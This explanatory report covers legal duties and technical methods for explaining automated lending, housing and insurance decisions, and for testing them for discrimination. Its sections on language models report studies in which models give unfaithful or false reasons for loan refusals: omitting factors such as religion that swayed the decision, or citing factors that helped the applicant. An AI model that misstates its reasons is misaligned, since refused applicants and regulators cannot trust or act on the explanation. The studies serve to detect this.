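The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach her result. She must be able to understand the explanation, so handing over a complex formula or a list of every computing step would not be enough. The court suggested that one suitable method would be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

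For the $9,000 loan, a European lender might write, "If you had been in your job for 14 months instead of eight, your score would have reached 65." That is more useful than giving "length of employment" as the reason, because the applicant knows what to change and how long it will take. But it could mislead an applicant who waits six months and misses another payment in that time, because the lender may refuse again. The lender should therefore state in the letter that the higher score assumes nothing else changes.

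Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the court did not let the company judge that claim itself. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right of access. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved. Colorado law favors companies more, since a deployer there can withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer it has done so.

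GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest for solely automated decisions, so a lender may argue that its loan officer made the decision. The *SCHUFA* ruling partly answers this argument by treating a score as a decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and covers decisions that a deployer takes based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes them.

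Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation using the AI system) for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so a private renter might use it if the landlord relied on an AI-generated credit score.

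The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. It may have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the chapter of high-risk duties that lawmakers postponed to 2 December 2027. But it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed chapter. A deployer that can already answer a GDPR request properly will have little extra to prepare.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. In consumer lending, the new Consumer Credit Directive largely provides it. The directive's right to human intervention includes a clear explanation of the credit check and a chance for borrowers to give their own view. A lender that refuses an application after automated processing must tell the borrower without delay that it used such processing. Each member state puts the directive into its own law, so the details and penalties vary.

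### Duties and remedies

| Rule | Trigger | What the person gets | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or worsens an account | The specific principal reasons, or the right to ask for them | Usually 30 days; 90 after an unaccepted counteroffer | Lawsuit within five years; regulators |
| FCRA notice | A consumer report contributes to adverse action | The reporting company's name, any credit score used, rights to a free copy and to dispute | None set | Mostly regulators only |
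| FCRA dispute | A person disputes an entry in a report | A free investigation; correction or deletion if the entry is wrong or unverifiable | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Lawsuit against the reporting company |
| Colorado, before use | Covered technology will materially influence a decision | Notice of its use and how to learn more | Before use | Attorney general only |
| Colorado, afterwards | An adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | The decision, the technology's role, and how to correct data or seek human review | 30 days after the decision | Attorney general only |
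| GDPR | A solely automated decision with significant effects | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Data protection authority; lawsuit |
| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit check using automated processing | On request, an explanation and a human review; notice of any refusal | Notice of refusal without delay | Set by national law |
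| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on most Annex III systems | On request, the system's role and the decision's main elements | None set; starting date unclear | Complaint to the market surveillance authority |

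## Can a model's true reasons for a refusal be found?

A lender that uses a points scorecard can calculate exactly how much each factor lowered an applicant's score, but only after choosing which other applicants to compare them with. That choice matters even more with a complex model, where several different lists of reasons can all be accurate. If a language model made the decision, its own explanation is weak evidence, so the lender has to test the reasons by changing the application and running it again.

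### A points scorecard

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × years of credit history − 1.5 × percentage of available credit used − 20 × recent credit applications

An applicant has three years of history, uses 60% of their available credit and has made four recent applications. Their score is 6 − 90 − 80 = −164, and the pass mark is −60. (A real lender would add a constant to avoid negative scores, which would not affect the reasons.)

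The CFPB's official commentary to Regulation B describes two ways to choose the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. Either way, it names the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Suppose applicants who just pass average 10 years, 40% and one application, while all applicants average 15 years, 15% and one application.

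| Factor | Points lost against just-passing applicants | Points lost against all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 14 | 24 |
| Credit used | 30 | 67.5 |
| Recent applications | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 104 | 151.5 |

The main reason for the refusal is recent applications when the applicant is compared with those who only just passed, but credit use when the comparison is with everyone who applied. The model and the applicant are the same in both columns. A letter with two reasons would list the same two either way, but the reason in a one-reason letter would depend on the comparison group.

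The commentary also allows any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to either of these. This standard is loose because the two approved methods can give different results. The just-passing group is usually the better choice, because a refused applicant wants to know what separated them from approval, and the average applicant may be far above the pass mark. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes a similar case for more complex models.

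Some refusals need no calculation. If a lender automatically turns down anyone with a bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to name the bankruptcy.

### Shapley values

A scorecard adds up points for each factor separately, but in many machine-learning models the effect of one factor depends on others. High credit use might add a lot of risk for someone who has just missed a payment and very little for someone who never has, so it can't be given a fixed number of points. Lenders can instead divide each applicant's score among the factors using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.

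The calculation starts with a reference applicant who passed. The lender replaces the reference's values with the refused applicant's values, one factor at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. The order can affect the size of the steps, so the lender repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For factor *j* out of *n* factors, the result is:

φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

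Here *S* is a group of factors that does not include *j*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. *v*(*S*) is the model's score when the factors in *S* have the refused applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. The sum covers every *S*, including the empty group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. The results for all the factors add up to the gap between the two applicants' scores.

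In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Whichever factor is counted first adds nothing, and the second adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives each factor 2. Late payments separately add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

A letter giving two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet reducing credit use alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors would. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

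Naming the factor that would help most if it alone changed can also fail to identify the reasons for a refusal. Suppose a model adds 4 to the risk score when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad for a particular applicant. Fixing only one would leave the score unchanged, so the refusal letter would name neither. The Shapley value would still assign 2 to each factor. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but Regulation B does not define a principal reason as the factor with the largest share.

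The example is a criticism of a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The researchers illustrated it with a reference applicant at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Such an applicant would probably pass easily, so the comparison could draw attention to shortcomings that did not matter. The method also allows a reference applicant close to the pass mark, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer.

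### How much the comparison group matters

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit records to measure how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first drawn at random from that group and then chosen for their similarity to the applicant. This switch changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. A lender could therefore have an almost perfect model and still be unsure which reason to put first.

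One applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The figures below are in log-odds, a scale on which adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of default.

| Factor | Against a random just-passing group | Against a similar just-passing group |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Card balance, limit and use | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |

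The random group also used 53% of its credit on average, so card use could not explain the refusal in that comparison. The similar group used only 27% on average, and everyone in it also had late payments, so card use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

The age of the file was also an odd reason for refusal. It ranked second when this applicant was compared with the random group, even though their oldest account was more than 24 years old. In the researchers' simulation, a newer file lowered the risk of people who used a lot of their credit. The calculation was therefore right, but an applicant with such an old account would be baffled to be refused for "length of credit history".

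Related inputs can also hide a reason for refusal. If a lender feeds the same late payment into a model through two inputs, the Shapley calculation can split the effect between them, and neither share may be large enough to appear in the refusal letter. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this for credit cards by treating the balance, limit and percentage used as one factor. They also point out that changing the percentage alone would create a record that nobody could have. But a lender that groups the three must still decide whether to tell the applicant that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

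An input can also hide the importance of a fact it is based on. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained models on 32,581 loan applications. A previous default ranked only 16th of 17 inputs in their most accurate model, apparently because the loan's internal grade already reflected it. A letter based on that ranking would leave out the default and give the grade as a reason, which comes close to telling applicants that the lender refused them because it had rated them poorly.

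### When two methods disagree

The number of model runs needed to calculate exact Shapley values doubles with each added factor. With six factors, the lender needs 64 runs for each comparison, and with 21 it needs more than two million. Most people therefore use SHAP, a family of methods that includes faster approximations. The main alternative is LIME, which fits a simple model to cases close to the applicant's and takes the reasons from that model. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), researchers on credit scoring mostly study these two methods.

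Pratama and Tseng applied SHAP and LIME to the same model. The two lists of the ten most important inputs shared eight, but the top three shared only one. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These were overall rankings, based on 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so the difference in samples may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, agreement on the top ten is of little help to a lender whose letter has room for only four reasons.

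Agreement would not prove the reasons were right either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability as a weakness of LIME and warns that people can manipulate SHAP results. A lender that tries several methods and comparison groups could keep whichever gives the most innocuous reasons. It should therefore choose its method before it sees any results and record the choice in the approval file.

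### Models that people can read

A lender can avoid these approximations by using a model whose workings people can follow, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute.

The usual objection to simpler models is that they are less accurate. Pratama and Tseng tested logistic regression, the method behind most traditional scorecards, against more complex models on 6,517 applications. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

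| Model | AUC | Defaults missed, out of 1,422 | Good borrowers wrongly flagged, out of 5,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.866 | 473 | 570 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.940 | 370 | 44 |
| Ensemble of five models | 0.954 | 364 | 40 |

At the cut-offs the researchers chose, the readable model would have turned away 530 more good borrowers than the ensemble. Those people would have received clearer explanations, but they should not have been refused. This is a strong argument against insisting on readable models regardless of the consequences.

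But a basic logistic regression doesn't represent readable models well. The study did not test a traditional scorecard, which divides each input into bands and so can capture more complicated patterns. In 2018 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues entered a contest run by the scoring company FICO with a readable model that they found as accurate as neural networks on FICO's home-equity loan data. How much accuracy a readable model loses evidently depends on the data and on how much work goes into building it. A lender should build the best readable model it can and measure the difference in accuracy on its own loans.

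Extra complexity can also improve accuracy very little. The ensemble caught only six more defaults than the random forest and wrongly flagged only four fewer good borrowers, but a lender that switched to it would have five models to explain.

A readable model lets the lender, a regulator or a court check the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the comparison group, as the scorecard at the start of this section shows.

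### "You would have been approved if..."

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. A European lender might say, for example, that the applicant would have been approved with 14 months in a job. This avoids having to divide a joint effect among several factors, but it is different from the principal reason that Regulation B requires, because fixing that reason alone may not be enough for approval.

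The applicant in the scorecard example needs another 104 points to pass. Having no recent applications would add only 80, and paying off all their cards would add only 90. They would pass with 30% credit use and one recent application, which would give them a score of −59, or with 40% credit use and no recent applications. The lender has to choose which of these changes to mention, and it should leave out changes that nobody can make, such as having opened a first account seven years earlier.

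The problem is worse when several rules each lead to refusal. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing with assets of more than $100,000 and a home it could live in. Either fact rules the family out. A language model explained the refusal by mentioning only the assets. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

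The study covered 20 language models and 141,750 explanations of refusals under fixed rules for computer access and public benefits. When several reasons applied, the strongest commercial models mentioned enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases that changing the mentioned reasons would reverse the decision. The smaller open models did so in 23% to 70% of cases. Even the commercial models averaged 84% when there were four or more separate reasons.

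Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Other language models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, but those ratings poorly predicted which ones would help. When three small models were asked to tell people exactly what to change, following their advice led to approval in only about a fifth of cases. Asking for every rule that applied improved the results of all 14 weaker models, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

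Lenders that use several hard cut-offs face the same difficulty. If an applicant fails three of them, the refusal letter should list all three, or the applicant may fix one and pay for another application that cannot succeed.

### When a language model writes the letter

Some developers use a language model to turn SHAP results into readable prose. A separate model has already made the decision, so there is a record to check the prose against. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models this way. One task was to explain the refusals of 100 applicants from a 1970s German credit dataset, using the three most important factors.

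Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant 98% of the time, compared with 60.5% for GPT-4o mini. Most mistakes across the study were what the researchers call "plausible falsehoods", in which a factor that had helped the applicant appeared as a reason for refusal. In the German data, for example, having no checking account counterintuitively lowered the predicted risk, and GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly.

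At 98% accuracy, a lender that sends 1,800 refusal letters a month, with three factors in each, would still get the direction of about 108 factors wrong every month. The mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini correctly identified the most important factor for 90% of men but only 65% of women, largely because it put the checking account first even when another factor mattered more. The two most accurate models showed no significant gaps of this kind.

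Pratama and Tseng describe a letter-like summary in which a small language model gave the wrong reasons for an applicant's high risk score. The applicant wanted to borrow $92,000, a full year's income, and the size of the loan was by far the biggest reason for the score. The model left this out and instead cited the applicant's age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered the score. A single case with an old model is little evidence of how often this happens. But the prompt had contained the correct figures, so a model given the right reasons can still leave them out of the letter.

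Pratama and Tseng suggest automatically checking that every factor in a language model's explanation was in the data it was given, that the explanation correctly states whether each factor helped or hurt the applicant, and that it includes the largest factor. If the explanation fails a check, the lender sends a standard template instead. For an ordinary refusal letter, the lender could use the template from the start. Software can insert reasons such as "late payments on credit accounts" from a fixed list, without any risk that a language model will embellish them.

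### When a language model makes the decision

If a language model both decides and explains, there is no separate score to check its explanation against. The model can produce a sensible paragraph about debt and income whether or not those facts determined the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications that differed in only one detail, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in the first and said the applicant's strengths outweighed the same ratio in the second. A refusal letter based on the first answer would have given debt as the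 reason, although the same debt had not prevented approval in the second.

According to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), an explanation can fail by omitting a factor that influenced the answer, as in the religion example, or by citing one that did not. Either failure in a refusal letter would breach the commentary to Regulation B.

A model's stated reason can also be false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between several options and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In a pilot test, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that was in the text. The equivalent in lending would be refusing an applicant for lack of proof of income when they had attached pay stubs.

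Rastogi then tested whether supplying facts that really were missing would change the models' choices. In the largest run, it did so more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, so the stated reasons seemed to have some influence. A second set of models showed no clear effect. The task was answering factual questions rather than making lending decisions, and larger models may do better.

There is less evidence from lending itself. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models estimate whether LendingClub borrowers would repay, then asked the models which facts counted for or against each borrower. The answers often did not match the SHAP results for the same models. SHAP is an approximation, so a mismatch does not prove that the model's answer was wrong.

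*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do in similar cases. This was true of every model tested, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model decides. But a lender has to give the principal reasons for each refusal, and a method that leaves about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected is not reliable enough for that.

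*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons may change its decision. If a lender gets a refusal first and asks for reasons later, the model may be justifying a decision it would not have made if it had been asked for reasons from the start. The lender should at least test the model with the same prompt it uses for live applications.

### What a lender can certify

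With a scorecard, a lender can make a precise statement and prove it. For the applicant in the first example, it could write in its records:

"This application scored 104 points lower than those of applicants who just passed. Recent credit applications and credit use account for 90 of those points. Improving either one alone would not have led to approval."

With a more complex model, the lender can truthfully state which version it used, which comparison group and method it chose, and how much of the gap in scores the named factors account for. It can test the reasons by replacing the applicant's values for those factors with values from applicants who narrowly passed, then running the model again. If the risk score barely changes, the letter gives the wrong reasons. The lender should also repeat the calculation with a second reasonable comparison group. If the leading reason changes, as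 it did for about a third of the simulated refusals, the letter should include both reasons if there is room.

The lender can't honestly certify that its list of reasons is the only correct one, or that the factors it names cause people to default. It should not promise that a particular change will lead to approval unless it has tested that change against the model and all its other rules. Even then, the promise holds only while the rules stay the same.

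A lender can certify much less about a decision by a language model. Suppose it runs a refused application 20 times and gets 19 refusals, then removes two late payments and gets 19 approvals in 20 runs. This is good evidence that the late payments mattered, but the lender still can't rule out that something nobody thought to test, such as a sentence about the applicant's church, mattered as much. The more free text an application contains, the less sure a lender can be that its list of principal reasons is complete.

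It is safer to have the language model extract facts from documents, staff or software check them, and a separate scoring model make the decision. The lender can then trace each reason to a checked fact and a known effect on the score. A lender that wants the language model to decide should first show, on closed applications, that the reasons it plans to send pass this kind of testing. If they don't, the lender cannot truthfully explain its refusals and should not use the model to refuse people.

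## How are lending, housing and insurance models tested for discrimination?

Testers compare a model's results for different groups, such as Black and white applicants. If they find a gap, they look for another version of the model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Legal pressure to do this in the United States depends on the product and the state. Since July 2026, the federal credit regulation has covered only intentional discrimination, while federal housing law and many states also restrict neutral rules that harm one group disproportionately without good reason.

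### Treatment, impact and proxies

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, including by choosing a neutral-looking rule in order to exclude them. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a rule is not automatically unlawful, because an organisation can defend it as necessary to its business.

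Leaving race out of a model prevents only the most obvious disparate treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. The student lender Earnest used a "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults associated with an applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants.

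Suppose two graduates have the same income, debts and payment history, but 12% of borrowers from the first graduate's college default, compared with 3% from the second's. A model that uses college default rates will rate the first graduate as riskier because of other borrowers' defaults. If Black students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, Black applicants will score lower on average, even though the model contains no data on race.

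Removing one proxy may change little, because a machine-learning model can often recover the same information from a combination of other inputs. Testers can check whether an input still predicts default within each racial group. If the college default rate predicts default among Black applicants and among white applicants separately, it contains information about repayment beyond its correlation with race. If it predicts default only when the groups are combined, it is mostly a proxy for race.

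An input that passes this check can still produce a gap between groups, because groups differ in wealth and past access to credit. Some groups also have less information in their credit files. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups, and estimated that equal precision would roughly halve the differences in mortgage approval rates between groups.

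A lender has to know or estimate applicants' race to run any of these tests. US mortgage lenders collect it, but Regulation B generally stops other lenders from asking, so they usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are wrong more often for some people, such as Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods, so the tests can misstate the gap between racial groups.

### One test, two models

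Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, then builds an alternative.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 700 | 690 |
| Approved in group B | 520 | 600 |
| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Total loans | 1,220 | 1,290 |
| Default rate | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Expected defaults | About 49 | About 53 |

Many testers investigate any ratio below 0.8, which they call the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from employee-selection guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is only a rule of thumb there, and it is not a pass mark for credit, housing or insurance. Where disparate-impact law applies, the outcome can depend on whether a lender can justify its model and whether it ignored a less discriminatory alternative, so a lender with a ratio of 0.74 might win and one with 0.81 might lose.

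The ratio of approval rates can also hide a large difference in refusal rates. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 92% of group B has a reassuring ratio of 0.94, yet it refuses people in group B four times as often. Testers should look at refusals as well as approvals. They also need enough applicants to rule out chance, as the section on experimentation explained. With 1,000 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to produce an 18-point gap.

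Comparing approval rates doesn't adjust for differences in risk. A lender could instead compare how often the model refuses people in each group who would have repaid, but different measures of fairness can conflict. If two groups default at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't correspond to the same risk in both groups and also produce equal rates of wrongful refusals and equal rates of wrongful approvals. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved versions of this result. The lender has to choose which measure matters most, preferably before it sees the results.

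### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The organisation then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. The applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the same need with less harm, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

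Developers can look for a less discriminatory model before anybody sues. They remove inputs one at a time, retrain the model with different settings, or penalize gaps between groups during training. These methods often work because many different models can predict default almost equally well. Developers use data on race to compare the candidate models, but the chosen model does not need race as an input.

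In the example, the alternative would be more profitable on the figures from the section on human review, where a repaid loan earned $600 and a default lost $4,000. The lender would make about $508,000 with the current model and about $531,000 with the alternative, because the income from 70 extra loans would exceed the losses from four extra defaults. Rejecting the alternative for its higher default rate, as the lender might, would therefore be a mistake. The current model would be more profitable only if each default cost more than about $9,700.

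The increase in defaults is also uncertain. With 1,220 loans, a measured default rate of 4.0% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 5%. The lender may also lack repayment records for some people whom only the alternative would approve, in which case part of the 4.1% is a prediction.

The decision is harder when the alternative would cost the lender money. The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The firm found a gap in approvals for Black applicants and an alternative that would reduce it, but by its final report in 2024, it and Upstart could not agree on whether the loss of accuracy was acceptable. American law does not specify how large a loss a lender must accept. Before searching for alternatives, a lender should therefore write down how much accuracy or profit it would give up. Otherwise, it will be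 tempted to set the limit just below the loss from the best alternative.

Some critics regard the search for a less discriminatory model as discrimination in itself, because the lender picks a model partly for its racial results. Supporters reply that the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case, partly supports each side. It stopped a city from discarding the results of a promotion exam because of the race of those who passed, but accepted that an employer may consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it. By analogy, a lender faces less legal risk if it compares models before launch than if it changes individual decisions afterwards.

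### The 2026 credit rule

Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Its commentary allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if the practice met a business need that could not "reasonably be achieved as well by means that are less disparate". The CFPB deleted the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July.

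The commentary now prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of protected characteristics. Intent is hard to find in machine learning because a model can learn a proxy that nobody at the lender has noticed. A lender that discovers the proxy and keeps it for profit may still lack intent under the usual test. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

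The Bureau argues mainly that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not cover disparate impact. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act does, largely because it forbids acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The ECOA has no such reference to effects and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Federal Reserve originally based the effects test on congressional committee reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to outweigh the text.

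The Bureau also worries that lenders will adjust decisions by race to avoid liability, which it thinks may raise constitutional problems. It says the effects test could burden AI developers and users, and so hinder models that would expand access to credit.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Perhaps the opponents' best argument is that a second section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgages and other property transactions, also lacks wording about effects, yet the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact. The Bureau replies that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted, and that the ECOA has no comparable exemption. Opponents also point out that the ECOA makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau thinks Congress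 may have been referring to degrees of intent.

The textual argument is serious, but the question is less settled than the new regulation makes it look. Two federal appeals courts have found that the ECOA covers disparate impact, although one of those rulings was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

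The CFPB accepts that, without the effects test for disparate impact, some people may be more likely to be refused credit or may pay more. It had no data to estimate how many, and expects other laws to limit the harm. The savings it predicts for lenders include the money they now spend on statistical testing and evaluating alternatives. The Bureau had already told Congress that its examiners and enforcement staff no longer used disparate impact, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

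Mortgages are the main exception because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business lending.

### Two lawsuits and the states

On 27 May, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy group, sued the Bureau in Washington, D.C., along with the nonprofit Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the Bureau broke the law on rulemaking. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed.

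The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so it applies to lenders now. The parties have until 12 January 2027 to finish filing written arguments, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs may first struggle to show that they have standing to sue. Mayer Brown (2026) points out that they must prove that the rule directly interferes with their core activities, and that NFHA lost a case against the federal housing department on this ground in 2018.

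The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They also challenge the rule's narrower ban on discouraging applicants and its new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their case for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

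A lender that stops testing may have a defence under the ECOA even if the plaintiffs win. The act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later finds that regulation invalid. It does not protect them from liability under state law.

Massachusetts reached a settlement with Earnest in July 2025. Besides the complaints about refusal notices, the attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. Earnest also used what the state called a "knockout rule" to refuse some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. The company agreed to stop using that rule and the college default rate, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the state.

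No court tested these allegations. They also rested partly on the ECOA, according to the National Law Review, so a similar case today would have to rely more on the state's own consumer protection law. Other states seem willing to bring such cases. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A nationwide lender would therefore save little by abandoning its discrimination tests.

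### SafeRent and the missing voucher

Mary Louis, a Massachusetts renter with a housing voucher and a reference covering 17 years, applied for an apartment in 2021. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord decline her. When she appealed with proof that she had paid rent on time, the management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

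Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and the management company in 2022. They alleged that the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. A housing voucher is a public subsidy that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The plaintiffs said it covers about 73% of the rent on average, so someone with a voucher and old credit card debt may be a much safer tenant than their credit record suggests.

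The plaintiffs argued under the Fair Housing Act that the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic renters, who are more likely to hold vouchers and to have low credit scores. Massachusetts law also protects people who receive housing assistance, so the plaintiffs could challenge the treatment of voucher holders directly. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge allowed the main claims against it to proceed.

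SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge approved the deal in November 2024. Of the $2.275 million settlement, $1.175 million went to a fund for applicants and the rest to legal fees and costs. For five years, the settlement generally bars SafeRent from giving landlords a score, or a recommendation based on one, for applicants with vouchers. An outside body that the plaintiffs accept must validate any new score for these applicants. In the meantime, landlords have to read the underlying records.

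The parties settled, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory or how well it predicted missed rent. The case still shows that a tester should first check whether the model leaves out something that makes one group a lower risk than it appears. Adding the voucher to the data could make the score fairer and more accurate.

SafeRent is the new name of the CoreLogic business that screened Mikhail Arroyo. In his case, the Second Circuit found in 2026 that the screening company had not caused the refusal, and WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE's criteria itself. Louis's lawyers alleged that SafeRent chose the factors in its score and kept their weights secret, even from landlords. A company that sells a finished score may be more exposed to liability than one that sells a filter landlords configure. However, the two courts are in different circuits, and neither is bound by the other's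 ruling.

### What remains of the federal housing rules

Renters can still bring disparate-impact claims in court under the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, but a statistical gap alone is not enough. The plaintiff must also identify a policy that caused it. In a case about a tenant-screening model, the plaintiff may have to get the supplier to reveal how the score works.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has repeatedly changed its disparate-impact rules. It set out a three-step test in 2013, made claims harder to bring in 2020, and restored the 2013 version in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed deleting the rules and leaving the matter to the courts. A landlord should check whether the deletion is final, but even if it is, only the Supreme Court or Congress can undo the 2015 ruling.

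HUD also withdrew its guidance on tenant screening in 2025, a year after issuing it. The guidance had advised landlords and screening companies to use only relevant and accurate records, let applicants challenge them, and check models for less discriminatory alternatives. That advice is still sensible, but renters probably lose more from reduced enforcement, because HUD investigates complaints for free and few people who have been turned down for an apartment can pay a statistician to test for discrimination.

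### Why insurers may charge some people more

Insurers set prices by risk. A 19-year-old driver is more likely to crash than a 45-year-old, and most states allow insurers to charge the younger driver more. State laws forbid rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", which traditionally means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. Under this standard, a difference in average premiums between groups is lawful if it matches the difference in their expected claims.

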